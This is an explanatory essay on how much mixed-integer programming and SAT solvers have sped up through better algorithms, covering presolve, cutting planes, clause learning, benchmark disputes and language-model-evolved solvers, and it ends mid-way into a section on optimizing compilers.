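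A primal heuristic looks for a good whole-number plan without guaranteeing that it will find the best. Rounding the LP plan down and hiring the saw gives 3 tables and 1 bench, for a profit of 16. Swapping the bench for a fourth table raises the profit to 17. This doesn't improve the bound, but every whole-number plan has a whole-number profit, so the case with a bound of 17.67 cannot beat 17 and the solver can skip its last two LPs.

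| Techniques | Bound from the first LP | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.91 | 7 |
| Heuristic | 20.91 | 5 |
| Presolve | 18.75 | 7 |
| Cut | 19.88 | 3 |
| Presolve and cut | 17 | 1 |

With both presolve and the cut, the solution to the first LP is 4 tables and one whole saw, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Branch and bound with cuts is called branch and cut, and all the leading MIP solvers use it.

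### Why fewer nodes matter so much

If every split creates two cases, a tree with d levels of splits can have 2^d cases at the bottom. If better bounds let a solver drop every branch ten levels earlier, the tree becomes about 1,000 times smaller. A faster computer or LP method only divides the time per node by some constant.

In Bixby's example from supply-chain scheduling, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) took 489,870 nodes and almost an hour to solve a model. CPLEX 11.0 (2007) added 215 cuts and solved it in 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. Faster hardware may explain some of the difference in time, but it does not reduce the number of nodes.

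Koch and colleagues ran old solvers on a Pentium III and new ones on a modern desktop. On the problem neos-1171737, the node count fell from 28,354 to 1 and the time from 32 hours to under 3 seconds. The speedup was almost 44,000-fold, of which the faster machine accounts for a factor of about 20. On mas76, the node count fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the speedup was 57-fold, which leaves a factor of about 3 for the algorithms. Fewer nodes explain only part of the gains, since air05 became 209 times as fast with slightly more nodes. Still, the number of problems solved at the root, out of 339 in the test set, rose from 2 to 25.

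In extreme cases, branch and bound never finishes. Suppose x and y can be any whole numbers, including negative ones, and the task is to maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1. The LP bound is 0.5. However the solver restricts x, y can shift to keep the sum at 0.5, so branching never ends. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 and rounds the right-hand side down to 0, which solves the problem. Bixby traced the failure of a customer's model to this pattern. The model had only 51 variables, but after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes, neither the best solution nor the bound had changed.

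### The backlog behind CPLEX 6.5

Most of these ideas were old by the time commercial solvers adopted them. George Dantzig and two colleagues solved a 42-city travelling salesman problem with LP and cutting planes in 1954, and Ralph Gomory published a general cutting-plane algorithm a few years later. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's commercial code, and in 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with a rival code, SCICONIC. Both teams solved practical problems that had looked intractable. According to Bixby, vendors still kept the basic MIP algorithms of the 1970s until the late 1990s, and their codes got faster only through better machines and LP methods.

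Bixby blames the delay on the success of the 1970s codes, which left the field stagnant. *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* (Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, 2016) adds that researchers thought general-purpose cuts such as Gomory's were useless in practice until Egon Balas and colleagues rediscovered them. People with a hard problem wrote their own branch-and-cut programs for it, and these outperformed the general solvers.

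Bixby (2020) credits a 1998 change in CPLEX's development to Edward Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who worked through some thirty years of published theory and built as much of it as they could into CPLEX 6.5, along with ideas of their own. Bixby later recompiled twelve CPLEX versions and ran them on identical machines, using 1,892 models from industry and academia. Version 6.5 was more than ten times as fast as version 6.0. The next largest gain between versions, nearly 5.5-fold, came in 1994 from a mature dual simplex method.

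Bixby had a stake in CPLEX, but academic experience supports the account. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch recall that from then on it was hard to write a specialized program that beat the general solvers. They also report that Martin's academic solver SIP performed as well as CPLEX in 1998, which suggests that the necessary ideas were available to anyone willing to implement them.

The tenfold gain is therefore a better measure of how fast CPLEX's developers adopted ideas than of how fast researchers produced them. Spread over the thirty years in which the theory accumulated, a factor of ten is one doubling every nine years.

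### What each component contributes

In an ablation study, researchers switch off one component of a solver and measure how much slower it becomes. Bixby and Rothberg found that CPLEX became about ten times slower on average without presolve at the root, and that only cutting planes had a larger effect. In *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming* (2014), Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues also call presolve and cutting planes by far the most important individual tools.

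Their paper describes such tools in Gurobi. Suppose a plan may include at most one of options A and B, at most one of A and C, and at most one of B and C. An LP allows half of each, for a total of 1.5 options. Presolve merges the three constraints into one, "at most one of A, B and C", which lowers the total to 1. Finding such simplifications takes time. Gurobi could test whether each constraint is redundant by solving a separate LP, but this is usually too slow, so it does this only in special situations. Removing a redundant constraint can even do harm, because a cut is redundant for whole-number plans, but deleting it would weaken the LP.

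Ablation results do not add up to the total speedup. In the saw problem, presolve saves no nodes on its own, but removing it from the solver that also uses the cut raises the node count from 1 to 3. Koch and colleagues note that one component can make another more effective, as here, but also that when one is turned off, the others often partly compensate. They conclude that nobody can meaningfully say how much each new feature contributed to the speedup since 2001. The vendors also keep many features secret.

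The LP method inside a mixed-integer solver affects its speed less than one might expect. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch found that SCIP, the academic successor to SIP, became only about 30 percent faster when it used CPLEX's much faster LP code instead of its own.

### The studies side by side

Koch and colleagues summarize three earlier studies of CPLEX, by Bixby and colleagues (2004), Andrea Lodi (2010), and Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling (2013). The comparison below also includes Bixby's test of 1,892 models and the 2022 study.

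| Study | What it compared | Problems | Period | Algorithmic speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodi | CPLEX 1.2 with 11.0 | 1,734 | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
| Bixby | Twelve CPLEX versions, gains multiplied | 1,892 | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 1.1 years |
| Bixby and colleagues | CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0 | 758 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 1.4 years |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | CPLEX 8.0 with 12.5 | 2,928 | 2002–2012 | 4.71 | 4.5 years |
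| Koch and colleagues | Virtual best of old and new solvers | 105 | 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years |

Lodi and Bixby compared the same versions of CPLEX under the same limit of 30,000 seconds, yet their results differ by a factor of more than 400. Lodi compared the first version directly with the last, whereas Bixby compared each version with the next, using the models that at least one of the two versions could solve, and multiplied the gains.

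Multiplying the speedups between successive versions can give a much larger figure than comparing the first and last versions directly. Suppose a test has two problems and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Version 1 solves problem A in 1,000 seconds, version 2 solves it in 1 second, and neither solves problem B. Version 3 solves both in 1 second each. The comparison of versions 1 and 2 counts only A and gives a factor of 1,000. The comparison of versions 2 and 3 gives a factor of 1 on A and at least 1,000 on B, for a geometric mean of about 32. Multiplying the two results gives about 32,000, but comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 1,000. The larger figure depends on the assumption that B sped up as much as A between versions 1 and 2, although neither version solved B.

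Lodi's figure is certainly too low, because CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15 percent of the models and each model it failed to solve counts as just 30,000 seconds. Bixby's figure rests on an assumption that can be checked only by running the old versions for years. A doubling time between 1 and 2.5 years seems reasonable for the whole period.

CPLEX 6.5 probably accounts for most of the 12-fold gain from 1997 to 2002. Progress was slower after that. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch estimate a speedup of about 17.5 times from SIP in 1998 to Gurobi in 2012, excluding gains from faster machines and multiple threads. This is a doubling about every three and a half years, and they regard it as a lower bound.

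The studies by Achterberg and Wunderling and by Koch and colleagues both cover the decade after 2002, but they differ too much to show that progress accelerated after 2012. Taken together, their speedup factors of 4.71 by 2012 and 50 by 2020 would imply a factor of almost 11 over the last eight years, or a doubling every 2.3 years. However, Achterberg and Wunderling followed a single solver with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The old version reached that limit on 732 models and the new one on 87, which lowers the measured speedup.

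Koch and colleagues compared the faster of two solvers at the start of the period with the fastest of three at the end, including Gurobi, which was first released in 2009. They set a 24-hour time limit and, as in their LP tests, let the new solvers use eight threads and dropped the quickest problems. They used the public MIPLIB collections and acknowledge that developers had tuned their solvers considerably to those problems. All of these factors except the exclusion of unsolved problems tend to raise the measured speedup.

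### Larger speedups on harder problems

The most consistent finding in these studies is that speedups were larger on harder problems, which overall averages hide. Between 1997 and 2002 the average speedup was a factor of 12, but on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours it was 528. In the study by Achterberg and Wunderling, it reached 78.6 on the problems that were challenging for CPLEX 8.0.

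Part of the measured speedup on hard problems comes from how researchers pick those problems. Reordering a problem's constraints can change a solver's running time a great deal, because the solver then breaks ties differently. Some problems therefore count as hard because the old solver was unlucky with them, and almost any other solver would do better. This kind of luck now matters less. When Koch and colleagues shuffled each problem ten times, the node counts of the new solvers, running on one thread, varied about half as much as those of the old ones.

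The rest of the effect is real and comes from how search trees grow. Improvements that shorten every branch save the most work on the largest trees, and faster hardware cannot substitute for these improvements. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch reran SIP on a machine about 30 times as fast as the 1998 machine and found that it solved only five more of 59 problems. Current solvers solved about ten more than SIP did on the new machine.

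Koch and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark within 24 hours on a modern computer. The new solvers' geometric mean time on those 149 was 104 seconds. The new solvers were three commercial ones, and all three solved 105 of the 149, so the result does not depend on a single solver. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a longer time limit would have added few.

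A day divided by 104 seconds gives 830, but Koch and colleagues refuse to call this a speedup. They show how easily one can inflate such numbers by calculating the "speedup" on MIPLIB 2017 in six ways:

| Time limit | Timeout counts as the limit | Ten times the limit | 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Over 20 years these figures give doubling times from 3.8 years down to 1.5 years, from the same solvers and the same problems.

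Many problems in older collections have since been solved, thanks to faster machines as well as better algorithms. *MIPLIB 2010*, the paper that introduced the 2010 collection, reports that 35 problems in the 2003 collection were unsolved when that collection appeared, and only four were by the end of 2010. SIP failed to solve one problem, dano3mip, in 1998, and Koch and colleagues still listed that problem as unsolved in 2022.

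### Smaller gains from each idea

Koch and colleagues observe that every new idea helps "an increasingly smaller subset of instances". IBM's own figures for CPLEX 12.10 are an example (IBM 2020). Better search restarts made the solver 12 percent faster on the 7 percent of models they affected, and better cuts of one type made it 10 percent faster on 5 percent of models. New heuristics made it 1 to 2 percent faster overall. The release was 5 percent faster than its predecessor on models that take more than a second and 10 percent faster on those that take more than 100 seconds.

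A 12 percent gain on 7 percent of models raises the average speed by 0.8 percent. Developers would need almost 90 such improvements to double the average speed, whereas the CPLEX 6.5 release alone achieved more than three doublings. The field has also become harder to enter. By 2012 SCIP and its companion programs had about 800,000 lines of code, and Koch, Martin and Pfetsch concluded that one person could no longer write a leading solver as a doctoral project.

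Koch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LP and MIP solvers are "still going strong", with significant algorithmic improvements in every release. The two observations are compatible, because a large team can produce many small improvements. But progress then depends more on how many ideas the team can implement and test than on any single discovery.

Gurobi's own figures are the longest recent series, but they are inconsistent. In his 2015 slides, Bixby reported a 38.6-fold gain from version 1.0 to version 6.5, over about six years, again by multiplying the gains between versions. In his 2020 article, he claimed 60 percent a year since 2009, which would be a factor of about 176 by 2020. In October 2025, Gurobi's website gave only a 91-fold gain since version 1.1, or one doubling about every two and a half years, on models in the range above 100 seconds and with timeouts counted at ten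 times the limit. Compared directly, the 2015 and 2025 figures would mean that the solver's speed barely more than doubled in ten years. That is too pessimistic, because multiplying gains between versions tends to give larger totals, but the claim of a steady 60 percent a year looks hard to defend.

Mittelmann's independent tests provide a check over a shorter period. He ran the solvable problems of MIPLIB 2010 with 12 threads in November 2016 and June 2018. Gurobi's average time fell from 76 to 60.9 seconds, CPLEX's from 85.7 to 73.4 and Xpress's from 158 to 95.3. The same version of the open-source solver CBC took 7 percent longer in 2018, probably because the set had grown from 211 to 220 problems. This rough control suggests that the other solvers improved slightly more than their times show. Gurobi became about 25 percent faster in 19 months, a rate that would double its speed in five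 years, or four after correcting for the harder set. Xpress improved much faster.

### Solvers in 2026

In Mittelmann's first run of the full MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, in November 2018, Gurobi solved 212 of the 240 problems within two hours, CPLEX 195 and Xpress 180. His tables no longer include any of the three, and licences for commercial solvers often forbid users from publishing comparisons.

In 2026, GAMS, a company that sells modelling software, released the MIPfeas benchmark, which lists open-source solvers by name but pools COPT, CPLEX and Xpress into virtual solvers. It does not include Gurobi. Each solver gets ten minutes for each of 233 MIPLIB 2017 problems.

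The main score is the primal integral, which measures how quickly a solver finds good plans, whether or not it can prove them optimal. At each moment the score takes the relative gap between the best plan so far and the true optimum, or 2 if there is no plan yet, and averages this over the ten minutes. In the saw problem, a solver that found the plan worth 16 immediately and the one worth 17 after five minutes would score 0.03. These are the results for October 2026, with shifted geometric means in the second column:

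| Solver | Primal integral | Problems with any plan | Problems proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual best of COPT, CPLEX and Xpress | 0.0044 | 232 | 212 |
| cuOpt (GPU) | 0.0088 | 232 | 86 |
| ReXi | 0.0103 | 223 | 113 |
| SCIP, concurrent version | 0.0168 | 223 | 115 |
| HiGHS | 0.0447 | 217 | 128 |
| SCIP | 0.0609 | 207 | 82 |
| CBC | 0.0980 | 191 | 77 |

The private research project ReXi and the concurrent version of SCIP both run several differently configured copies of SCIP in parallel and let them exchange solutions and bounds. This reduces the primal integral to between a sixth and a quarter of that of ordinary single-threaded SCIP.

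The GPU solver, cuOpt, has changed most. On the same type of NVIDIA chip, its primal integral fell from 0.0887 in March 2026 to 0.0426 in April, 0.0393 in September and 0.0088 in October. GAMS attributes the April improvement to software alone. The benchmark's set-up changed in October, but cuOpt's score on a larger GPU also fell by a factor of almost four that month, so the new release is the most likely cause. By this measure, cuOpt is now better than the average of the three commercial solvers, 0.0122.

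cuOpt proved optimality on 86 problems, compared with 212 for the commercial group's virtual best. The historical speedups measure the time taken to prove optimality, so fast GPU heuristics would add little to them. The heuristics are more useful to someone who needs a good schedule within a minute and does not need proof that it is optimal.

Changes in hardware can easily hide or imitate progress at this scale. On one Intel desktop processor, HiGHS proved 103 problems optimal with version 1.12.0 and 107 with version 1.15.1. Version 1.15.1 then proved 128 on the machine that GAMS introduced in October. The virtual best of the three commercial solvers fell from 214 to 212 with the same change of machine, even though all three had new versions, so these counts are not reliable evidence of whether those solvers improved.

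Choosing a solver's settings for a particular problem used to need an expert, but it has also been automated. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), a vendor's report on its own product, states that automatically chosen settings let CPLEX 12.9 solve 232 of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, more than any other solver it considered. If the result carries over to new problems, users could get much of the speed they are missing by changing the settings of solvers they already have. Results on this benchmark are not enough to tell whether it does, because the problems are public and the vendor could have fitted the settings to them.

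## SAT solvers and the dispute over their recent progress

A MIP solver can drop a case as soon as an LP shows that nothing in it beats the best solution found so far. A SAT problem has nothing to maximize, so a SAT solver can rule out a case only by finding a contradiction in it. In the late 1990s, researchers found a much better way to use those contradictions. Researchers still disagree about how much solvers have improved since then.

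### Backtracking and clause learning on one formula

Take a formula with five clauses:

1. (a or b)
2. (not a or not c or d)
3. (not a or not c or not d)
4. (c or e)
5. (not a or c or not e)

The classic method dates from the early 1960s and is named DPLL after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable at a time. After each guess it looks for clauses in which all literals but one are false, a literal being a variable or its negation, and makes the last one true. This step is called unit propagation. If DPLL takes the variables in alphabetical order and tries "true" first, the search runs like this:

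1. It guesses that a is true, which forces nothing.
2. It guesses that b is true, which forces nothing either.
3. It guesses that c is true. Clause 2 now requires d to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false, which is a conflict.
4. It undoes the last guess and makes c false. Clauses 4 and 5 now conflict over e.
5. Both values of c have failed, so it goes back to b, makes it false, and runs into the same two conflicts again.
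6. It goes back to a and makes it false. Clause 1 forces b to be true, and making c true satisfies everything else.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in the solver Grasp in 1996, starts with the same three guesses but then works out the cause of the conflict. Clauses 2 and 3 cannot both hold when a and c are true, whatever the value of d, so the solver adds a new clause, (not a or not c). Because b played no part in the conflict, the solver jumps back past b to the guess that a is true, where the new clause forces c to be false. Clauses 4 and 5 then conflict over e, so the solver learns (not a or c). Together, the two learned clauses rule out a being true, so the solver never tries it again.

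DPLL ran into four conflicts and CDCL ran into two. With ten irrelevant variables like b between a and c, DPLL would run into 2,048 conflicts, while CDCL would still run into two.

Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks, which makes them useful for comparing the two methods. Fichte and colleagues ran both on 200 problems, using a machine from 2019 and a limit of 900 seconds. The DPLL solver solved 4 of the problems and the CDCL solver solved 98.

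### Techniques that followed

Clause learning spread together with two ideas from Chaff, a solver from 2001. The first, watched literals, speeds up propagation. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its literals are false, so the solver watches two literals in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for another literal to watch. The watched literals don't need to be updated when the solver backtracks.

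Chaff also used a branching heuristic (a rule for choosing the next variable to guess) that took little computation. Grasp chose guesses that satisfied as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of calculation. Chaff instead gave each variable a score that rose when the variable appeared in a new learned clause and faded over time, so the search stayed close to recent conflicts.

A bad early guess can trap a solver in an unproductive part of the search. Solvers therefore restart from time to time, dropping their guesses but keeping what they have learned. Around 2003, restarts were still mostly random. Rsat won the 2007 competition with rapid restarts and phase saving, which gives each variable the value it last had so that the solver returns to roughly the same part of the search. In 2016, a version of MapleSAT alternated between few restarts, which suit satisfiable formulas, and frequent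 restarts, which suit unsatisfiable ones.

Learned clauses also pile up and slow the solver down. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, chooses which clauses to keep by counting how many separate guesses led to the literals in each one. The first learned clause in the example has a count of two, for the guesses about a and c. Clauses with low counts tend to be the most useful.

Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search. Its most important step is variable elimination, which replaces the clauses containing a variable with combinations of them that don't contain it, if the formula doesn't grow too much. Eliminating d and e from the example leaves (a or b), (not a or not c) and (not a or c). Eliminating c then leaves (a or b) and (not a), which solves the problem without any guesses. SatELite, a preprocessor with this step, won the 2005 competition by a wide margin when paired with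 MiniSat, a compact CDCL solver.

In 2009 PrecoSAT became the first winner to keep simplifying the formula during the search, a practice called inprocessing. The hard part is deciding when to simplify and for how long. One inprocessing technique, vivification, tests whether a clause can lose some of its literals. MapleSAT applied it to learned clauses in 2017.

Unlike CDCL, local search starts with a value for every variable and flips one at a time to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. It cannot prove that a formula has no solution, but it can suggest values for CDCL to try. Researchers usually credit local search for the solver Kissat's gain in 2020, though Biere and colleagues note that their older solver, CaDiCaL, already used it.

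### The Time Leap Challenge

The experiment by Fichte and colleagues pitted two decades of better algorithms against two decades of faster machines. Three new solvers ran on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and three old ones on a 3 GHz Xeon server from 2019. Each run had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory. The researchers also ran the remaining combinations and some other solvers, including MiniSat. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 200:

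| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Virtual best of these three | 87 | 124 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Virtual best of the last three | 124 | 198 |

Individually, the new solvers on the old machine did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one, but the two virtual best solvers tied at 124 solved instances. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

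The tie suggests that the algorithmic and hardware speedups were of similar size on these problems, but the experiment only counts solved problems, so it gives no speedup factor or annual rate for either. Researchers have still used it to estimate the returns to research effort.

The MiniSat row matters more than the contest itself for judging whether progress slowed. On the 2019 machine, the best count of problems solved rose from 93 for a solver from 2003 to 178 for one from 2008, and then only to 195 over the next eleven years. These counts can't distinguish a slowdown from steady progress, because the problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Solvers of that period could already handle most of them, which left only 22 for later solvers to gain.

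Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus", mainly because nobody checked the answers. On one problem, zChaff and Grasp report a solution although none exists, and zChaff does so within 0.1 seconds without making any guesses. They found nine such discrepancies among the old solvers on new hardware, not counting problems that only zChaff solved, and seven among the new solvers on an old Sun machine. They argue that correcting these errors would make the new solvers look much better. Discounting nine wrong answers out of 124 would turn the tie into a modest lead for algorithms, though more of zChaff's answers may be wrong.

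### Slow progress or stagnation?

Marques-Silva in a 2019 talk and Sakallah in a 2023 seminar said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough for close to two decades. The claim hurt because it came from the inventors of clause learning, and Biere and colleagues set up the SAT Museum partly to refute it.

The researchers ran 24 solvers, from the winner of a 1992 competition to the 2022 winner, on a 2016 server with a time limit of 5,000 seconds. The 2,000 problems came from the competitions of 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. They kept the six sets apart because Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the annual competition, had suggested that the way organizers now select problems might favour newer solvers. On the 2011 set, which should be free of this bias, they found the same progress as on the others.

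Yearly gains were small between occasional jumps, and the 2021 winner even ranked above the 2022 winner on the 2022 problems. One jump came around 2006 with preprocessing, and another appeared in 2016 on the older problem sets but only in 2019 on the newest ones. Biere and colleagues attribute the second jump to local search, to resetting the variables' preferred values during the search, and to more aggressive variable elimination. They also grouped the solvers by similarity in running times and found three main clusters: solvers from before preprocessing, those from then until 2016, and those since. This suggests that a few widely adopted techniques account for much of the change.

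So solvers did not stagnate. Whether there was a breakthrough depends on the standard and on when the two decades begin. If they end in 2023, preprocessing arrived at the edge of the period, which leaves only the less clear-cut jump between 2016 and 2020. Nothing in the Museum's results since 2006 resembles the change from DPLL to CDCL, and by that standard Marques-Silva and Sakallah have a good case. Biere and colleagues do not calculate a speedup, and they leave it to later work to determine which techniques caused the gains.

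The researchers admit they have a stake in the result, and it is considerable. All of them take part in the SAT Competition or help to organize it, and Biere wrote or co-wrote several of the winning solvers. The Museum's code, patches and log files are public, so a sceptic could at least check the runs.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from incremental solving, in which a program calls a SAT solver thousands of times on a formula that changes slightly between calls. Many programs use solvers this way. One example is MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. Biere and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT problems and found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems. Marques-Silva has a stake in this dispute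 too, but the result is plausible, because time-consuming simplification saves time overall in a single run of an hour but may not in a call that takes a fraction of a second.

Other studies that Biere and colleagues cite are more favourable to the new solvers. Bruno Dutertre tested solvers from 2019 on formulas from reasoning about fixed-width computer arithmetic. These solvers did better than MiniSat, but they ranked differently than in the competition. In a study of backbones, the variables that have the same value in every solution, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin, even though finding backbones is also an incremental task. Developers of incremental applications may therefore have gained much less than the competition results suggest, but the gain depends heavily on the application.

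### Competition winners from 2024 to 2026

The competition's problems change every year, so the winners' totals can't be compared across years. The only results since the Museum's last solver are comparisons within each year.

In 2024 a new version of Kissat took first place on satisfiable problems, on unsatisfiable ones and overall. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* describes the runners-up as "far behind", although they descend from earlier versions of Kissat. The 2025 contest was closer. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB first with 327 of 400 problems solved, Kissat itself second with 321 and a third Kissat variant with 317. The winner solved ten more satisfiable problems than Kissat but four fewer unsatisfiable ones. Its penalized average time was 2,265 seconds against Kissat's 2,423, but the penalty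 for the six extra problems Kissat left unsolved accounts for 150 of those 158 seconds, so the score is very weak evidence of relative speed.

*Our FLoC 2026*, by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes (2026), reports the latest competition results. The winner of the main track, which allows one processor core per problem, combined Kissat with the symmetry breaker Satsuma and solved 276 problems. For example, a formula might require 11 pigeons to each have their own hole when there are only 10 holes. Swapping two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged, but an ordinary solver doesn't detect this and refutes essentially the same arrangement many times. A symmetry breaker adds clauses that exclude the duplicates. The idea is not new, and Kissat with Satsuma had also entered in 2025 without reaching the top three in any category. Either Satsuma improved a lot in a year or the 2026 problems suited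 it better.

More hardware helped surprisingly little. SAtRes's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 problems with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds per problem. The 800-core system had 32 times as much total processor time as the sequential winner and solved 25 more problems.

Every main-track winner from 2020 to 2026 builds on Kissat or CaDiCaL. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* records that Biere received a special award in July 2026 for such open-source code. A shared base lets a small team win by changing a single component, but it also makes much of the field's recent progress depend on one group's code.

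### Solvers evolved by language models

Researchers first used language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide the search, and later let them edit whole programs. The results so far are:

| System | What the models changed | Test problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAT | Heuristics in a CDCL solver | 19 sets | Better than MiniSat on 12 sets and than Kissat on 4 |
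| AutoModSAT | Heuristics in a modular solver | Sets from several applications | 30 percent better than leading solvers |
| AE-Kissat-MAB | Mainly one function in Kissat | 400 problems from the 2025 competition | 327 solved, against 321 for Kissat |
| SATLUTION | Entire solver programs | The same 400, in a separate test | 347 solved, against 331 for Kissat |

The first two results show the value of specialization more than progress in general-purpose solving. *AutoSAT* compares its solvers with versions of MiniSat and Kissat whose numerical settings had also been tuned, which is a fair test, but Kissat still won on most sets. Sun, Ye and colleagues present AutoModSAT in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025). They first split a solver into modules, because language models struggle with the tangled code of existing solvers, and then had a model search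 for better heuristics for each set of problems. The resulting solvers beat tuned versions of the leading solvers on most sets. The models thus found improvements that tuning numerical settings could not, but a heuristic that suits one application may not help with another.

AE-Kissat-MAB, the official winner of 2025, had to handle new problems of many kinds. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* that they used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose them and Claude 3.7 to write the code. The models mainly changed the function that chooses between two branching heuristics at each restart. That function is a bandit, a rule that tries several options and gradually favours the one that works best. A team had already won with such a bandit in 2021, so the models improved a known technique.

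SATLUTION is the most ambitious of the four. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave two Claude models five solvers from the 2024 competition. One model planned changes and the other wrote them. Each new version had to compile, pass 115 simple tests, and produce answers and proofs that an independent program could check. Versions that passed ran on all 400 problems from 2024, and the results guided the next round. After 70 rounds, the researchers tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 problems, which had not been used in the process. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 and Kissat 331, both slightly more than in the official contest.

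Yu and colleagues describe this as a victory over human-designed winners, which is true of Kissat but wrong for AE-Kissat-MAB. SATLUTION beat Kissat by 16 problems, a substantial margin in a contest where 10 problems separated first place from third. The margin may be slightly inflated if the researchers chose the best three solvers by their 2025 results. The whole process cost roughly $11,000 to $15,000, mostly for 90,000 hours of processor time.

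People still did much of the work. The researchers wrote the initial rules, the correctness checks and the evaluation program. In an early trial without the rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse. Fully automatic runs often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors. The models could plan programming tasks well but lacked the SAT knowledge to choose a direction, so the researchers supplied the high-level strategy in the later stages.

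The improvements that Yu and colleagues list are mostly refinements and combinations of published techniques. Symmetry breaking, for example, was already in one of the five original solvers. The models added bandits that control several parts of the solver at once, including how much effort goes into vivification, and stored the lists of watched literals more compactly. They also tried deriving several candidate clauses from each conflict and keeping the best, but the extra work cancelled much of the benefit. Nobody knows which of these changes produced the gain, because the evolved code differs from the original by more than 10,000 lines and Yu and colleagues did not try switching off the components one by one.

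Gains came quickly in the first five to ten rounds, when the models combined the strengths of the five solvers, and more slowly after that. The models worked on unsatisfiable formulas while their feedback was mainly the number of problems solved, and turned to satisfiable ones once it also included the penalized average time. All of this looks like the tuning that human developers do, but far more thorough.

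The organizers of the 2026 SAT Competition reacted by creating separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which cannot win the regular prizes under the competition's rules. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *LLM For Algorithm Design* that an AI-tuned solver also had to beat the best solver made without AI to receive an award. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology did this on satisfiable problems in the parallel track. In the team's system, language models propose changes to the solver's code and an evolutionary search discards the ones that fail.

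AI has also produced a fundamentally new idea about SAT, but it doesn't speed up any solver. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve formulas with three literals per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by one of their models. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions, with a proof that a computer can check. Stefan Szeider, one of the researchers behind the Time Leap Challenge, calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

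## Optimizing compilers and Proebsting's law

Compilers have improved much more slowly than LP and MIP solvers. Most direct tests of old C compilers against new ones give doubling times of 20 years or more, compared with roughly one to six years for the solvers.

### One loop through a compiler

Suppose a program stores 1,000 prices in an array b and needs the discounted prices in an array a. The function price(x, member) returns 0.9 × x if member is 1 and returns x otherwise. The program loops over i and sets a[i] = price(b[i], 1). Leaving aside the counting from one price to the next, a compiler can reduce the work like this:

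| Step | Loop body afterwards | Calls | Tests | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a[i] = price(b[i], 1) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inlining | if 1 = 1, a[i] = 0.9 × b[i], otherwise a[i] = b[i] | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Constant propagation | a[i] = 0.9 × b[i] | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Vectorization | the same for four prices at a time | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Inlining copies the body of the function to the place that calls it. Constant propagation then fills in the known value of member, which makes the test unnecessary, so the compiler deletes it together with the branch for non-members. Vectorization uses instructions that work on several numbers at once. In register allocation, the compiler chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers, a small set of slots that are much faster to read than memory. The factor 0.9, the counter and the addresses of the two arrays all fit, so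 the loop uses memory only to read b and write a.

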